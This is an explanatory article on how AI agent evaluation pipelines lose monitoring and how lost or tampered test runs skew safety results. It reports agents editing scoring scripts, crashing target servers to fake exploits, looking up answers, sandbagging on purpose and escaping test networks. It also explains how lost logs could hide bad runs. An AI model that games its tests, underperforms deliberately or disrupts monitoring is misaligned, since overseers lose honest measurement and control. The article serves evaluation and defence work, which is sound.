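# Resilience of AI evaluation pipelines against disruption and loss of monitoring

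## What an AI evaluation pipeline is and how it loses sight of an agent

An AI evaluation pipeline is the whole chain that tests an AI agent and produces a result. An agent here is a language model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through a task in many steps with little human help. Developers test their agents before release to learn what the agents can do and whether they stay within the limits of the task. Public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also run their own tests.

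A pipeline consists of the tasks, a sandbox (the isolated computing environment in which the agent should stay), a harness (the software that gives the agent its task and tools, runs it and collects what it does), a scorer (the program or model that decides whether a run passed), logs, monitors and the people who read the results. Most of these parts are ordinary software, which can fail when servers overload, processes crash, somebody resets a machine or a file ends up with the wrong contents. If this happens during a test, an agent that misbehaved can appear to have passed or to have never been tested. Loss of monitoring means any state in which an agent acts while the records or alarms meant to cover it are absent, late, incomplete or false.

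### From task to published result

*Handling Errors*, a page in the manual for UK AISI's testing software Inspect, uses a capture-the-flag exercise as a simple example. The agent has to find a hidden string of text, the flag, on a computer.

The evaluator first writes the task file. UK AISI describes an Inspect evaluation as combining a dataset of samples, a solver that produces an answer for each sample, and a scorer that evaluates the output. Here each sample pairs the agent's instructions with the correct flag. At this stage there is no agent to record, and only the harness reads the file.

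The harness then starts the sandbox, in this case a Docker container (a lightweight isolated system on a shared machine). It gives the agent its instructions and one tool, a command line with a 120-second time limit. The agent proposes a command, the harness runs it in the container and returns the output, and this repeats until the agent gives an answer or reaches a limit. Each exchange goes into the transcript, the record of one agent run, which holds the messages, the reasoning where available, and the tool calls with their outputs.

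A transcript of this kind contains only what passed through the harness. If the agent's command starts a program that keeps running in the background, the transcript contains the command, but only telemetry, the data that systems emit about processes, files and network connections, shows what the program did afterwards. For an agent that browses the web, *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) lists navigation traces, event logs, token counts, response times, screenshots and console logs, and warns that after an attack through the browser such data may be false or obscured by noise. An independent channel is therefore valuable. This is a source of telemetry that the tested agent cannot reach and that does not fail together with the transcript, such as a network log on a separate machine.

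Some pipelines also have a monitor, which is a program or second model that reads the transcript or telemetry during the run and can raise an alarm. The capture-the-flag example has no monitor. Its only automatic reader is the scorer, which checks whether the flag appears in the agent's answer but not how the agent got it.

The scorer deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), an audit of an agent benchmark, points out that benchmarks treat the scorer as the definition of success and therefore do not test it. An error in the scorer then goes undetected, because the scorer is what would have detected it. The scorer can also be defective when its verdict is correct, since the defect can lie in what it leaves behind after running.

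Inspect saves the log of all this in a folder named "logs" under the current working directory, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*, and people can open it in a viewer. The folder is an ordinary one by default, so the log's safety depends on who or what else can write to it. A saved log may also go unread. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a UK AISI review of 6,390 test transcripts, many of them equivalent to dozens of pages. At ten minutes each, one person would need about half a working year to read them. Evaluators have therefore begun to use other models to read transcripts. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, for example, discusses AI tools that the centre built to find cheating in its own tests.

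The pipeline's final output is a percentage. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), which draws on a close reading of hundreds of agent logs, argues that a pass/fail result discards most of what happened between task and outcome. There is also no settled practice for publishing the rest. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that closed in March 2026, acknowledges that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. Readers of the published figure usually cannot tell whether the logs behind it were complete.

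### The fifth layer of MAESTRO

Security engineers use threat models, which are ordered lists of what can go wrong in each part of a system. Ken Huang, who co-chairs the AI safety working groups of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, invented a threat model for AI agents called MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome). *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) divides an agent system into seven layers, from the foundation model up to the marketplace where agents meet their users. The fifth layer is "Evaluation and Observability", and one of its six threats is "Denial of Service on Evaluation Infrastructure".

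Denial of service means making a system unavailable or too slow to do its job, by overloading or crashing it. It is one of six categories in STRIDE, Microsoft's classic threat model, and Huang lists it separately for data stores, agent frameworks, servers and evaluation infrastructure. A server outage stops the agent and its users complain, but if the evaluation infrastructure goes down, the agent may well keep running while the people monitoring it lose service. Huang says the purpose of attacking the evaluation infrastructure is "to prevent proper testing and detection of compromised behavior". Compromised behaviour here covers harmful or out-of-scope conduct by an agent, whether an attacker caused it or it arose in the agent itself.

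The other five threats in the layer are easy to confuse with this one, but they differ in what the evaluator has afterwards.

| Threat in the fifth layer | What happens, according to Huang | What the evaluator has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service on evaluation infrastructure | Someone disrupts the testing process | No record, or part of one |
| Manipulation of evaluation metrics | Adversaries tilt a benchmark with poisoned datasets or biased test cases | A full record of an unfair test |
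| Compromised observability tools | Attackers put malicious code into the monitoring system | A monitor that runs but hides things |
| Evasion of detection | The agent disguises its behaviour so as not to trigger alerts | A genuine record of a disguised agent |
| Poisoning observability data | Someone alters the data that go into the monitor | A sound monitor with false input |
| Data leakage through observability | Logs or dashboards expose sensitive information | An intact record that too many people can read |

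Evasion has the largest literature of the problems related to loss of monitoring. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and Sahin, 2026) compares it with malware that recognises an analyst's test machine and acts harmlessly until it is running elsewhere. Evasion can work even when every part of the pipeline is functioning. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* lists a case in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, and that it should answer wrongly on purpose. The score was misleading, but the transcript was intact and reading it was enough to find the problem, whereas a denial of service may leave no transcript.

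Threats that involve volume are harder to classify. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, part of a community playbook built on the seven layers, lists "Observability Overload", in which an attacker hides the signs of an intrusion among masses of legitimate-looking log entries. The logs are complete, but the monitor can no longer pick out the intrusion. The playbook also lists human reviewers who face more agent output than they can examine and start to approve it by habit. Both could count as poisoned data or as denial of service. Denial of service seems the better fit, since there is more material than the monitor or reviewer can read.

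The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review on 22 June, reorganises the framework into ten layers in three domains. These follow the architecture in its companion paper, *AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026): infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge (layers 1 to 3); agency, environment and execution (layers 4 to 7); and governance and accountability (layers 8 to 10). Monitoring now sits with governance, safety and identity management in the layers that span the whole system. It arguably belonged there from the start, because a monitoring failure affects every other layer. The alliance's summary of the new version does not cover individual threats, and the table uses the 2025 definitions. Huang's *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents* (August 2026) still uses the seven layers.

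### Four ways of losing sight

For deciding whether to believe a test result, it is more practical to sort failures by what is wrong with the record than by what an attacker does, as threat models do. There are four possibilities.

The harness may fail to record what the agent does. Suppose the disk that holds the logs fills up at 2 a.m., and the harness stops writing while the container keeps running. The agent works on until someone arrives at 9 a.m., and no one can reconstruct those seven hours. People may overlook an empty log more easily than a missing one. The release notes for UK AISI's Inspect include a fix for truncated logs, which the software used to read as empty and now reports as errors.

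A record can also exist but reach a person too late. In April 2026, Claude models being tested by Anthropic and its partner Irregular attacked real companies' systems over the open internet. According to Huang, Anthropic discovered this in a retrospective review that began on 23 July. Time to alarm, the time from the first harmful or out-of-scope action to the first alert that reaches a person, was around three months. In one run, the agent published a malicious software package that ran on fifteen outside machines in roughly an hour, so even carefully reading the logs the next day would have been too late to protect those machines.

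Gaps are harder to notice than delays, because the rest of the record looks normal. Until UK AISI fixed a fault in Inspect, turning off sandbox event logging for one task could also remove events from another task running at the same time. Gaps can also occur when the evaluator doesn't have access to the logs. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia and observe that a human supervisor may have only an agent's final output, while the events that matter took place in an earlier tool call and another company controls the logs. They are discussing agents in everyday use, but an evaluator who tests through an outside contractor can end up in the same position. Monitoring coverage, the share of agent activity that a monitor examines, is the figure to ask for, though it is useful only if someone knows how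 much activity there was in total.

Finally, the record can be false. For example, an agent training a classifier could edit the script that measures accuracy so that it prints a figure the classifier never reached. The log would be complete and on time, but the accuracy figure would be wrong. This is the worst of the four for the evaluator, who may investigate a missing, late or patchy record but has less reason to question a false one that looks normal.

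### Attackers, agents and accidents

When a log is empty, evaluators can't tell from the log alone whether someone outside flooded the log server, the agent under test interfered with it, or the disk was full.

Huang's definition suggests an outside attacker who has tampered with an agent, wants it to pass, and disables the test that would expose it. None of the works named here reports a real case of this. The documented cases come from tested agents and from accidents or misconfiguration. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attack would look like a crashed evaluation, and evaluations often crash for ordinary reasons. Still, anyone setting priorities by what has happened so far would start with the other two causes.

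An agent under test has an advantage over any outsider because the evaluator has already given it access and tools. The prospect of a high score is enough to motivate tampering, even without a plan to escape notice. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) measured how often this happens without a scripted attack, using two agents on three machine-learning tasks with 40 episodes per task. In half of the episodes, the agent proposed or made a change to the evaluation script or to the way the pipeline computed or reported the metric. When the agent could change the evaluation code, half of the runs ended with a compromised result. When the experimenters locked the code, the observed rate fell to zero. Three tasks are a small sample, and the zero covers only the kinds of tampering the benchmark could detect, but locking the code took little effort and worked against the agents' most common form of tampering.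 Agents can also do damage far beyond their own scores. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke out of a research network and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Accident and misconfiguration cover all unintended failures. The two faults in Inspect are examples, as is the origin of the Anthropic incidents. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access and was inside a simulation, but a container misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about gave it live access. Huang notes that describing a restriction in a prompt does not enforce it.

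Huang also complains that both companies treated output filters and monitoring as if they had to be turned off together. An evaluator who wants to measure the most dangerous things a model can do has to turn off the filters that block dangerous output, but can still monitor the run. Huang was working from the companies' first public accounts, so his reading of what they switched off is provisional.

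The causes also combine. For example, a configuration error gives an agent access it shouldn't have, the agent uses it, and no alarm goes off because of a separate mistake someone made months earlier. The important difference for defenders is that an agent, unlike an accident, can adapt to their precautions. A backup log on the same machine is a reasonable precaution against a crashed process but a poor one against an agent with write access to that machine.

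### When the scorer times out

Much depends on what a pipeline does when one of its checks breaks. For example, a pipeline may use a language model as a scorer and give it sixty seconds to read each transcript and decide whether the agent left the scope of its task. If a transcript is very long and the server is busy, the time may run out before the scorer reaches a verdict, but the results table will still have a row for that run.

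A fail-open pipeline carries on as if the check had passed. This can happen by accident, for example when every row starts as "no violation" and the scorer overwrites only the rows where it finds a violation. A fail-closed pipeline either stops or leaves the row marked as unscored, and the run does not count as safe until someone has repeated it or read the transcript.

Inspect can sit between the two. It does not score failed samples, so none counts as a pass, and it displays a warning in the terminal and log viewer. The evaluator can also set a tolerance for failed samples. In its capture-the-flag example, UK AISI sets this at 10 per cent, so an evaluation of 200 samples can finish with 20 missing. But readers who see only the resulting percentage will not see the warning, and lost runs (those that crashed, timed out or left no complete record) can distort a safety result if they are not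 a random subset of all runs.

Giving every timed-out run a zero is cautious in a test of good conduct, but not in a test of dangerous capabilities. There, a zero means that the agent failed to do the dangerous thing, so a pipeline that crashes often will make the agent look harmless. Failing closed therefore has to mean withholding the reassuring conclusion, whatever score that requires.

The same choice comes up wherever a human has to approve an agent's action in time. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes approval systems that execute a request automatically if no reviewer answers, so an attacker can submit risky requests when no one is available to review them. This is the same flaw as in the results table, except that here the unchecked action goes ahead. The paper recommends rejecting requests that time out and escalating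 them to someone else. A generative model drafted the paper's list of threats, which experts then reviewed, and this entry is a plausible design flaw rather than a recorded incident.

If an evaluation fails closed, anyone who can break the check, including the agent, can halt it. A flaky server will also halt it several times a week. Denial of service then delays the evaluation instead of producing a false pass. That is usually the better outcome, but the engineers on duty have to deal with the interruptions. As one safeguard, Huang proposes testing network isolation before each run, but he remarks that if the test hangs, the first engineer it annoys will disable it.

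## How lost test runs distort a safety result

If an evaluation continues with some runs missing, the evaluators still have to calculate a percentage, and their rule for handling the missing runs can decide whether the agent passes. Suppose a developer will release an agent only if it shows compromised behaviour in at most 1 per cent of test runs. In 1,000 runs, the agent leaves the scope of its task 20 times, or 2 per cent, so it should fail. But a disruption destroys the records of 65 runs: 16 of the 20 bad ones and 49 of the 980 clean ones. The evaluators now have 935 complete runs, 4 of them bad, and cannot tell from the records what happened in the other 65.

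| Treatment of the 65 lost runs | Bad runs counted | Reported rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 4 of 935 | 0.43% | Pass |
| Count them as passes | 4 of 1,000 | 0.4% | Pass |
| Count them as failures | 69 of 1,000 | 6.9% | Fail |
| Rerun each until its record is complete | about 4.3 of 1,000 | 0.43% | Pass |
| (If no record had been lost) | 20 of 1,000 | 2% | Fail |

Only the harshest rule gives the right verdict, and it overstates the rate more than threefold.

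Benchmark builders use all of these rules, sometimes by accident. *Group of Skills* (2026), a study of how agents retrieve skills from a library, drops runs that ended in an outage, a crash or a logging failure. That is reasonable when measuring how well an agent works, but in a safety test a logging failure is one of the events to worry about. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on biological data, counts crashed runs as failures. It also compares the results with a complete reference run and adds a failure for every missing evaluation. Safety evaluators would benefit from making the same comparison, because a program that only counts log files will overlook a run that left no file.

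A broken scorer can count lost runs as passes without anyone intending it. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In one task, a faulty build had left the scorer without the correct answer, and it accepted outputs that the repaired scorer rejects. The average pass rate on that task fell from 53.3 to 36.7 per cent after the repair.

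### Why rerunning gives the same answer as dropping

Rerunning looks like the careful option, since the final table has 1,000 complete records and no gaps. The trouble is that the disruption acts on the reruns as well. In the example, the record of a bad run survives with probability 4/20, or 0.2, and the record of a clean run with probability 931/980, or 0.95. The probability that a run is bad, given that its record is complete, is therefore:

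P(bad | complete) = (0.02 × 0.2) / (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.95) = 0.004 / 0.935 ≈ 0.43%

A replacement run enters the table only if its record is complete, so each of the 65 replacements has a 0.43 per cent chance of being bad. Together they add, on average, about 0.3 bad runs to the 4 already there. The evaluators need about 70 attempts to get the 65 replacements, which fill the gaps in the table but leave the rate as biased as before.

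Fixing the fault before rerunning the lost tests helps only a little. The 65 replacement runs then reflect the agent's true rate of 2 per cent and add 1.3 bad runs on average, for a total of 5.3 in 1,000, or 0.53 per cent. The agent still passes because the other 935 runs are the ones that survived the disruption, and only 4 of those were bad. To recover the true rate, the evaluators would have to repair the pipeline and repeat all 1,000 runs.

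*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents on electrical engineering tasks, retries only failures attributed to infrastructure. Retrying the agent's own failures would turn the test into a search for its best attempt. The benchmark also reports results with and without retries, and records why earlier attempts failed. If the example were reported this way, readers would see 65 lost attempts beside the 0.43 per cent and could ask about them. The bias would remain, however, as long as misbehaviour makes a run more likely to crash.

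### Missing at random or missing because of the behaviour

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) describes data as missing at random when the process that removes them is statistically independent of the outcomes. If the 65 records had been lost this way, they would have included 1.3 bad runs on average, leaving 18.7 among the remaining 935. That is 2 per cent, so dropping the lost runs would not have biased the measured rate.

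In the example, the disruption removed 80 per cent of the bad records and 5 per cent of the clean ones. The effect is easiest to see in odds, here the number of bad runs per clean run:

observed odds = true odds × (survival rate of bad runs / survival rate of clean runs) = (20/980) × (0.2/0.95) = 4/931

This formula does not include the total share of lost runs. A pipeline that loses half of its runs will still report the right rate, give or take sampling error, if good and bad runs are equally likely to be lost. But if the disruption destroys only bad runs, even a small loss can make the rate badly wrong. Losing 11 records is then enough to pass the agent, because it leaves 9 bad runs out of 989, or 0.91 per cent.

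For this reason, a high completion rate offers little reassurance. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, reports evaluation coverage, the share of planned runs that were scored. In its supplementary experiments, it scored 2,062 of 2,073 runs, or 99.47 per cent. It attributes the 11 missing runs to runtime failures, and nothing suggests otherwise. But even if 11 runs were missing from a test of only 1,000, coverage would be 98.9 per cent, which most readers would take as a sign of a well-run test.

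Losses can depend on behaviour without anyone intending it. An agent that goes out of scope may run for longer, start more processes and fill more of the disk, so it is more likely to hit a limit that kills the run. Evaluators can sometimes correct for this. For example, if long tasks crash more often and also give the agent more opportunity to misbehave, evaluators can calculate the misbehaviour rate separately for long and short tasks and weight each rate by the number of runs planned. This works only if crashes are unrelated to behaviour among tasks of the same length. Evaluators can't confirm this from the surviving records, because they would need the missing outcomes.

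Manski considers the assumption that data go missing at random rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. He is writing about social and medical data, where people drop out of studies for their own reasons. The assumption is even less justified in agent tests, because the agent may be able to delete the data.

Non-random loss of test runs can affect a result even when the cause is known. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 agents could speed up 32 scientific programs. The provider's safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's runs after flagging cybersecurity or biology content. The paper reports that the agent scored 59.4 per cent with those runs counted as failures and 65.6 per cent on the other 29 tasks. Because the system stopped the runs over their content, it would be hard to argue that they were missing at random.

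### Worst-case bounds

Manski's alternative is to assume nothing about the missing data and report every rate they allow. Let q be the unknown share of lost runs that were bad. The overall rate is the rate among complete runs times their share, plus q times the share of lost runs:

P(bad) = (4/935) × 0.935 + q × 0.065 = 0.004 + 0.065q

If every lost run was clean, q is 0 and the rate is 0.4 per cent. If every lost run was bad, q is 1 and the rate is 6.9 per cent. The true rate for these 1,000 runs lies between the two, and the gap of 6.5 percentage points equals the share of runs lost. The pass mark of 1 per cent falls within this range, so the agent passes only if no more than six of the 65 lost runs were bad.

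More testing does not narrow the range. If the evaluators did 100,000 runs and the same proportions were lost, the bounds would still be 0.4 and 6.9 per cent. A larger sample reduces the error from chance, which adds to the uncertainty in these bounds, but the number of missing records grows with the sample. Manski advises collecting better data rather than more.

Even wide worst-case bounds are useful for a pass/fail decision, because they show whether the test has settled the question. The usual complaint is that they are too wide. The statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similar analysis for surveys in 1954, but Cochran later played it down because the values it gave were too large to be useful. Manski, who began the formal analysis of such bounds in 1989, replies that stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions but make them less credible, which he calls the Law of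 Decreasing Credibility.

The example shows how a seemingly generous assumption can mislead. Suppose the evaluators assume that lost runs are up to ten times as likely to be bad as complete ones. The upper bound then drops to 0.68 per cent and the agent passes, although the lost runs were in fact about 58 times as likely to be bad.

The same arithmetic applies to published results. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent software and model on 12 tasks in repairing and running computer infrastructure, with three attempts at each task, for 648 attempts in all. Only 515 attempts had action logs, and 16 of those were flagged for risky commands. If the other logged attempts were clean, between 2.5 and 23 per cent of all 648 attempts had risky commands. Gao and colleagues warn that this assumption may not hold, because the absence of a flag does not prove that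 anyone reviewed every action. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no flags, but only 3 of its 36 attempts had logs, so the lack of flags is almost no evidence of how it behaved.

### Examining ten of the lost runs

An independent channel can supply the better data. Suppose a network log on a separate machine covers all 65 lost runs and would show whether the agent contacted a system outside its task. The evaluators pick ten of the runs at random. The probability that all ten were clean is the number of ways to choose ten from the 49 clean runs, divided by the number of ways to choose ten from all 65:

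(49/65) × (48/64) × … × (40/56) ≈ 0.046

They therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad run. The chance would have been about 4 per cent if the lost runs had been no worse than the complete ones, so even one bad run is strong evidence that the losses depended on behaviour. A typical sample would contain two or three bad runs. Two in ten suggest about 13 in the 65 and a total rate of 1.7 per cent, which is a rough estimate but much closer to the truth than any rate in the table.

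Ten clean runs would not be enough to pass the agent, though. If seven of the 65 runs were bad, just enough to fail the agent, a sample of ten would miss them all 29 per cent of the time. The evaluators would need to find 22 clean runs in a row to bring that risk below 5 per cent. At ten minutes each, they could examine all 65 in about eleven hours, which seems a short time to spend on a release decision. The calculation assumes that the channel would reveal the bad behaviour, but a network log, for example, would record an unauthorised connection and not an edit to a local file.

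### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, a similar choice changed a published capability estimate more than twentyfold. METR (2026), an independent tester of AI models, was measuring the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

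GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding them left no data for several of the informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

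METR had detected the cheating and knew which attempts were affected, so these runs were not lost in the same sense as those in the 1,000-run example. But it did not have the result of an honest attempt. Because this was a test of capabilities, counting the doubtful runs as failures produced the most reassuring of the three figures. METR still concluded that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so this part of the judgement depends on the developer's own evidence.

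### Ordinary faults as cover

Agent tests crash so often that a deliberate disruption may not stand out. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6 per cent of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Anthropic's system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the memory specified for the task, even briefly.

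Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 per cent under strict limits to 2.1 per cent with three times the specified resources, and to 0.5 per cent with no limit. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict limits. On SWE-bench, another coding benchmark, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the test configurations are documented and matched. It also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, but did not measure this.

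Tripling the resources allowed under the strict limits cut errors by more than half but hardly changed the scores. Most of the runs that crashed under the strict limits would have failed anyway. Dropping them would have inflated the score, so these accidental losses were not missing at random. In one task, for instance, some models start by installing a large set of software libraries and run out of memory before writing any of the solution, so their own choice of method causes the crash.

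Other pipelines lose far more runs. Buchanan and colleagues filtered out roughly 27 per cent of trials as infrastructure failures before analysing how agents fail on the repaired version of Terminal-Bench. They kept the trials that ran out of time, and 11.8 per cent of these passed when the scorer checked what the agent had left behind, so a timeout is also an unreliable sign of failure. Time limits can also distort comparisons. A 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT 5.4 closed when both had more time.

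Losing 65 runs in 1,000 would look ordinary, because the rate is close to what Anthropic saw before it changed its settings and about a quarter of what Buchanan and colleagues filtered out. An attacker who needed to remove only 11 bad runs could hide them within the 2.1 per cent error rate that remained at three times the resources. Counting crashes will not expose such removals. Evaluators have a better chance if they look at what the agents were doing just before the crashes, provided that some record survives.

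### Is it workable to fail every lost run?

A rule that counts every lost run as a failure would, if applied literally, make many tests impossible to pass. An agent that never misbehaves would exceed the 1 per cent limit if 11 of its 1,000 runs crashed. At Anthropic's error rate of 2.1 per cent, it would lose 21 runs and fail. If 27 per cent of runs were lost, no agent could pass. Anyone who wanted to keep a sound agent off the market could also do so by crashing 11 of its runs.

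This objection mostly disappears if the pipeline fails closed without treating a lost run as proof of misbehaviour. The result stays "undetermined" until the evaluators have examined the lost runs or repeated the whole test. If the independent channel shows that all 65 lost runs of a sound agent were clean, the agent passes, and the attack has delayed the result by about a day. Repeated attacks would cause longer delays, but each would leave another batch of lost runs to explain.

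Evaluators can also safely retry some failed runs. Gao and colleagues retry a run if a fault occurs before the agent starts work, when there is no behaviour to lose. Once the agent has started, they score the run whatever happens, so that "an agent cannot earn a retry by breaking its own environment". If the damage prevents the scorer from running, they give the attempt zero and report it as uncovered. In a safety test, the equivalent would be to leave the result undetermined.

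Counting every failure after the agent's first action against the agent is strict, because this includes provider outages in the middle of a run. Sorting failures by cause seems fairer but is easier to exploit. Anthropic counted containers killed for using too much memory as infrastructure errors, whereas Liu and colleagues score running out of memory as the agent's failure. If a pipeline automatically retries memory crashes, an agent that can fill the memory can replace a bad run with a new one. Evaluators who want to allow retries after the start should limit them to faults the agent could not have caused, and keep the original run in the count until they know what happened in it.

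## Agents that interfere with their own tests

An agent can also pass a test by crashing the system it is told to attack. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI reported cases of this from a search of the centre's old test transcripts. Some cybersecurity tasks required the agent to attack a server through a particular security flaw. Several agents instead crashed the server with a generic denial-of-service attack, which requires no knowledge of the flaw, and the scorer counted this as success. *RewardHackingAgents*, the March 2026 experiment, covers more direct interference, since its agents could edit the script that scored them. In both cases, the agent could change something the scorer relied on.

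### CAISI's search of its old transcripts

CAISI built its transcript review tool on Inspect. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the tool gives a language model the transcript, a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, and information about the task, including the original score and the intended solution. Three models review each transcript. Each reports any cheating it finds, with a confidence from 1 to 10 and the numbers of the relevant messages so a person can check them. CAISI counted a detection if the average confidence was at least 5, and people checked every case where cheating had produced a pass.

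CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the reviewer models struggled to tell from a transcript whether the agent had solved the task. On capture-the-flag exercises, they also flagged legitimate solutions, but they became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the official solutions.

CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built the task. This applies whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule, because the measurement is wrong either way.

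| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of logs with a false success |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 capture-the-flag tasks) | Found flags or walkthroughs on the internet | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 software bugs) | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (15 tasks) | Crashed the target server | 4.8% |

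All four figures are lower bounds, because the tool may have missed some cases. The first three are based on very few transcripts. On Cybench, GPT-5 cheated successfully three times and o3 once. In about 2,500 runs by five models on SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up newer code in two tasks and o4-mini got past the tests illegitimately in five.

Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, but none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents edited the tests, but this had no effect because the scorer restores the original tests before grading.

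### Server crashes that counted as exploits

In CVE-Bench, the agent has to exploit a given CVE (a software flaw listed in a public catalogue) and show that it has done so by causing a specified effect on a target server, such as creating a file or making the server unresponsive. The scorer repeatedly checks the server for that effect. In one task, the intended exploit was a request that would send the server into an infinite loop. GPT-4o instead sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and the scorer recorded a success.

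The scorer gave credit because the server was unresponsive. It would presumably also have done so if the server had run out of memory for an unrelated reason.

A pass rate calculated from these logs would be at least 4.8 percentage points too high on average, but the error differed between models. CAISI found such false successes by Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o, and in some tasks several models found the same loopholes. Each of the 15 tasks is worth 6.7 percentage points, so if two models are equally skilled and only one uses a loophole in a single task, its score will be higher by that amount. CAISI's *Background* to the review says that loopholes effectively penalise models that stick to the intent of the instructions.

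Overstating a dangerous capability is at least the cautious error when deciding whether to release a model. But the score also hides the fact that an agent went outside its task, because one that floods a server instead of exploiting the flaw is still credited with skill.

Newer models still try to cheat. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports attempts by every model checked for cheating in its cyber evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for five models, from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). These rates count attempts, so they are not comparable with CAISI's figures, which count false successes. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and believes that undetected cheating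 has not inflated those results.

### CAISI's advice to evaluators

CAISI recommends reviewing transcripts, closing loopholes, stating the rules clearly and agreeing on standard conditions for each benchmark. It now plans to run coding tests entirely offline. In cyber tests, agents may install software packages and access websites on an approved list.

It also rewrote its CVE-Bench instructions, which had not required agents to use the specified flaw. Under the new version, causing the outcome some other way, "such as using a generic denial-of-service attack", counts as a failure. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms from the review tool.

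Evaluators then have to enforce the rules. CAISI suggests finding and discarding the offending runs if they are rare or, if they are common, adding a model to the scorer that marks them as failures. Discarding them seems worse, since it leaves the kind of gap in the results that raised METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 11 to 71 hours. Marking them as failures counts every run, but it may understate what the agent could have done honestly.

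Evaluators need standard conditions because they often don't know how others have run the same test. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and learned of the difference only from transcripts that other evaluators had posted.

### Editing the script that computes the score

In *RewardHackingAgents*, an agent tries to improve a machine-learning model that assesses credit risk, classifies images or labels sentences as positive or negative. For each episode, the harness copies the training script, evaluation script and data into a fresh folder. The agent proposes changes to the files, and the harness applies them, trains the model and evaluates it. The agent can cheat by changing how the evaluation script calculates or reports the result, or by letting the training script read the test data.

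The experiment uses three kinds of evidence to detect this interference. A hash, a short fingerprint of the evaluation script, changes if anyone edits the file. A log records the files that each script opens. The experiment also compares the reported result with one calculated by a trusted script.

A mismatch between the two results does not count as cheating without other evidence. In control runs where the agent changed nothing and no protection was in place, the results differed in 7 of 120 episodes with one model and 4 of 120 with the other. With this rule, the detectors produced no false positives.

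The experiment compared four levels of protection. A scripted attacker tried both kinds of cheating in 120 episodes per level for each of two language models. Ordinary agents, prompted only to improve the result, ran in 240 episodes.

| Protection | Scripted attacker edits the scorer | Scripted attacker reads test data | Ordinary agents with a compromised result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always succeeds | Always succeeds | 50% |
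| A trusted copy calculates the score | Never succeeds | Always succeeds | 0% |
| Training cannot read test data | Always succeeds | Never succeeds | 50% |
| Both | Never succeeds | Never succeeds | 0% |

The ordinary agents never tried to read the test data, so a trusted scorer would have been enough for them. It would not have stopped the scripted attacker, which used whichever route was left open and succeeded every time.

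The zeros in the last column are expected, because changes to the agent's copy cannot affect a score calculated from a trusted copy. This is a good reason to use a trusted copy, but the zeros are not evidence that the agents became more honest.

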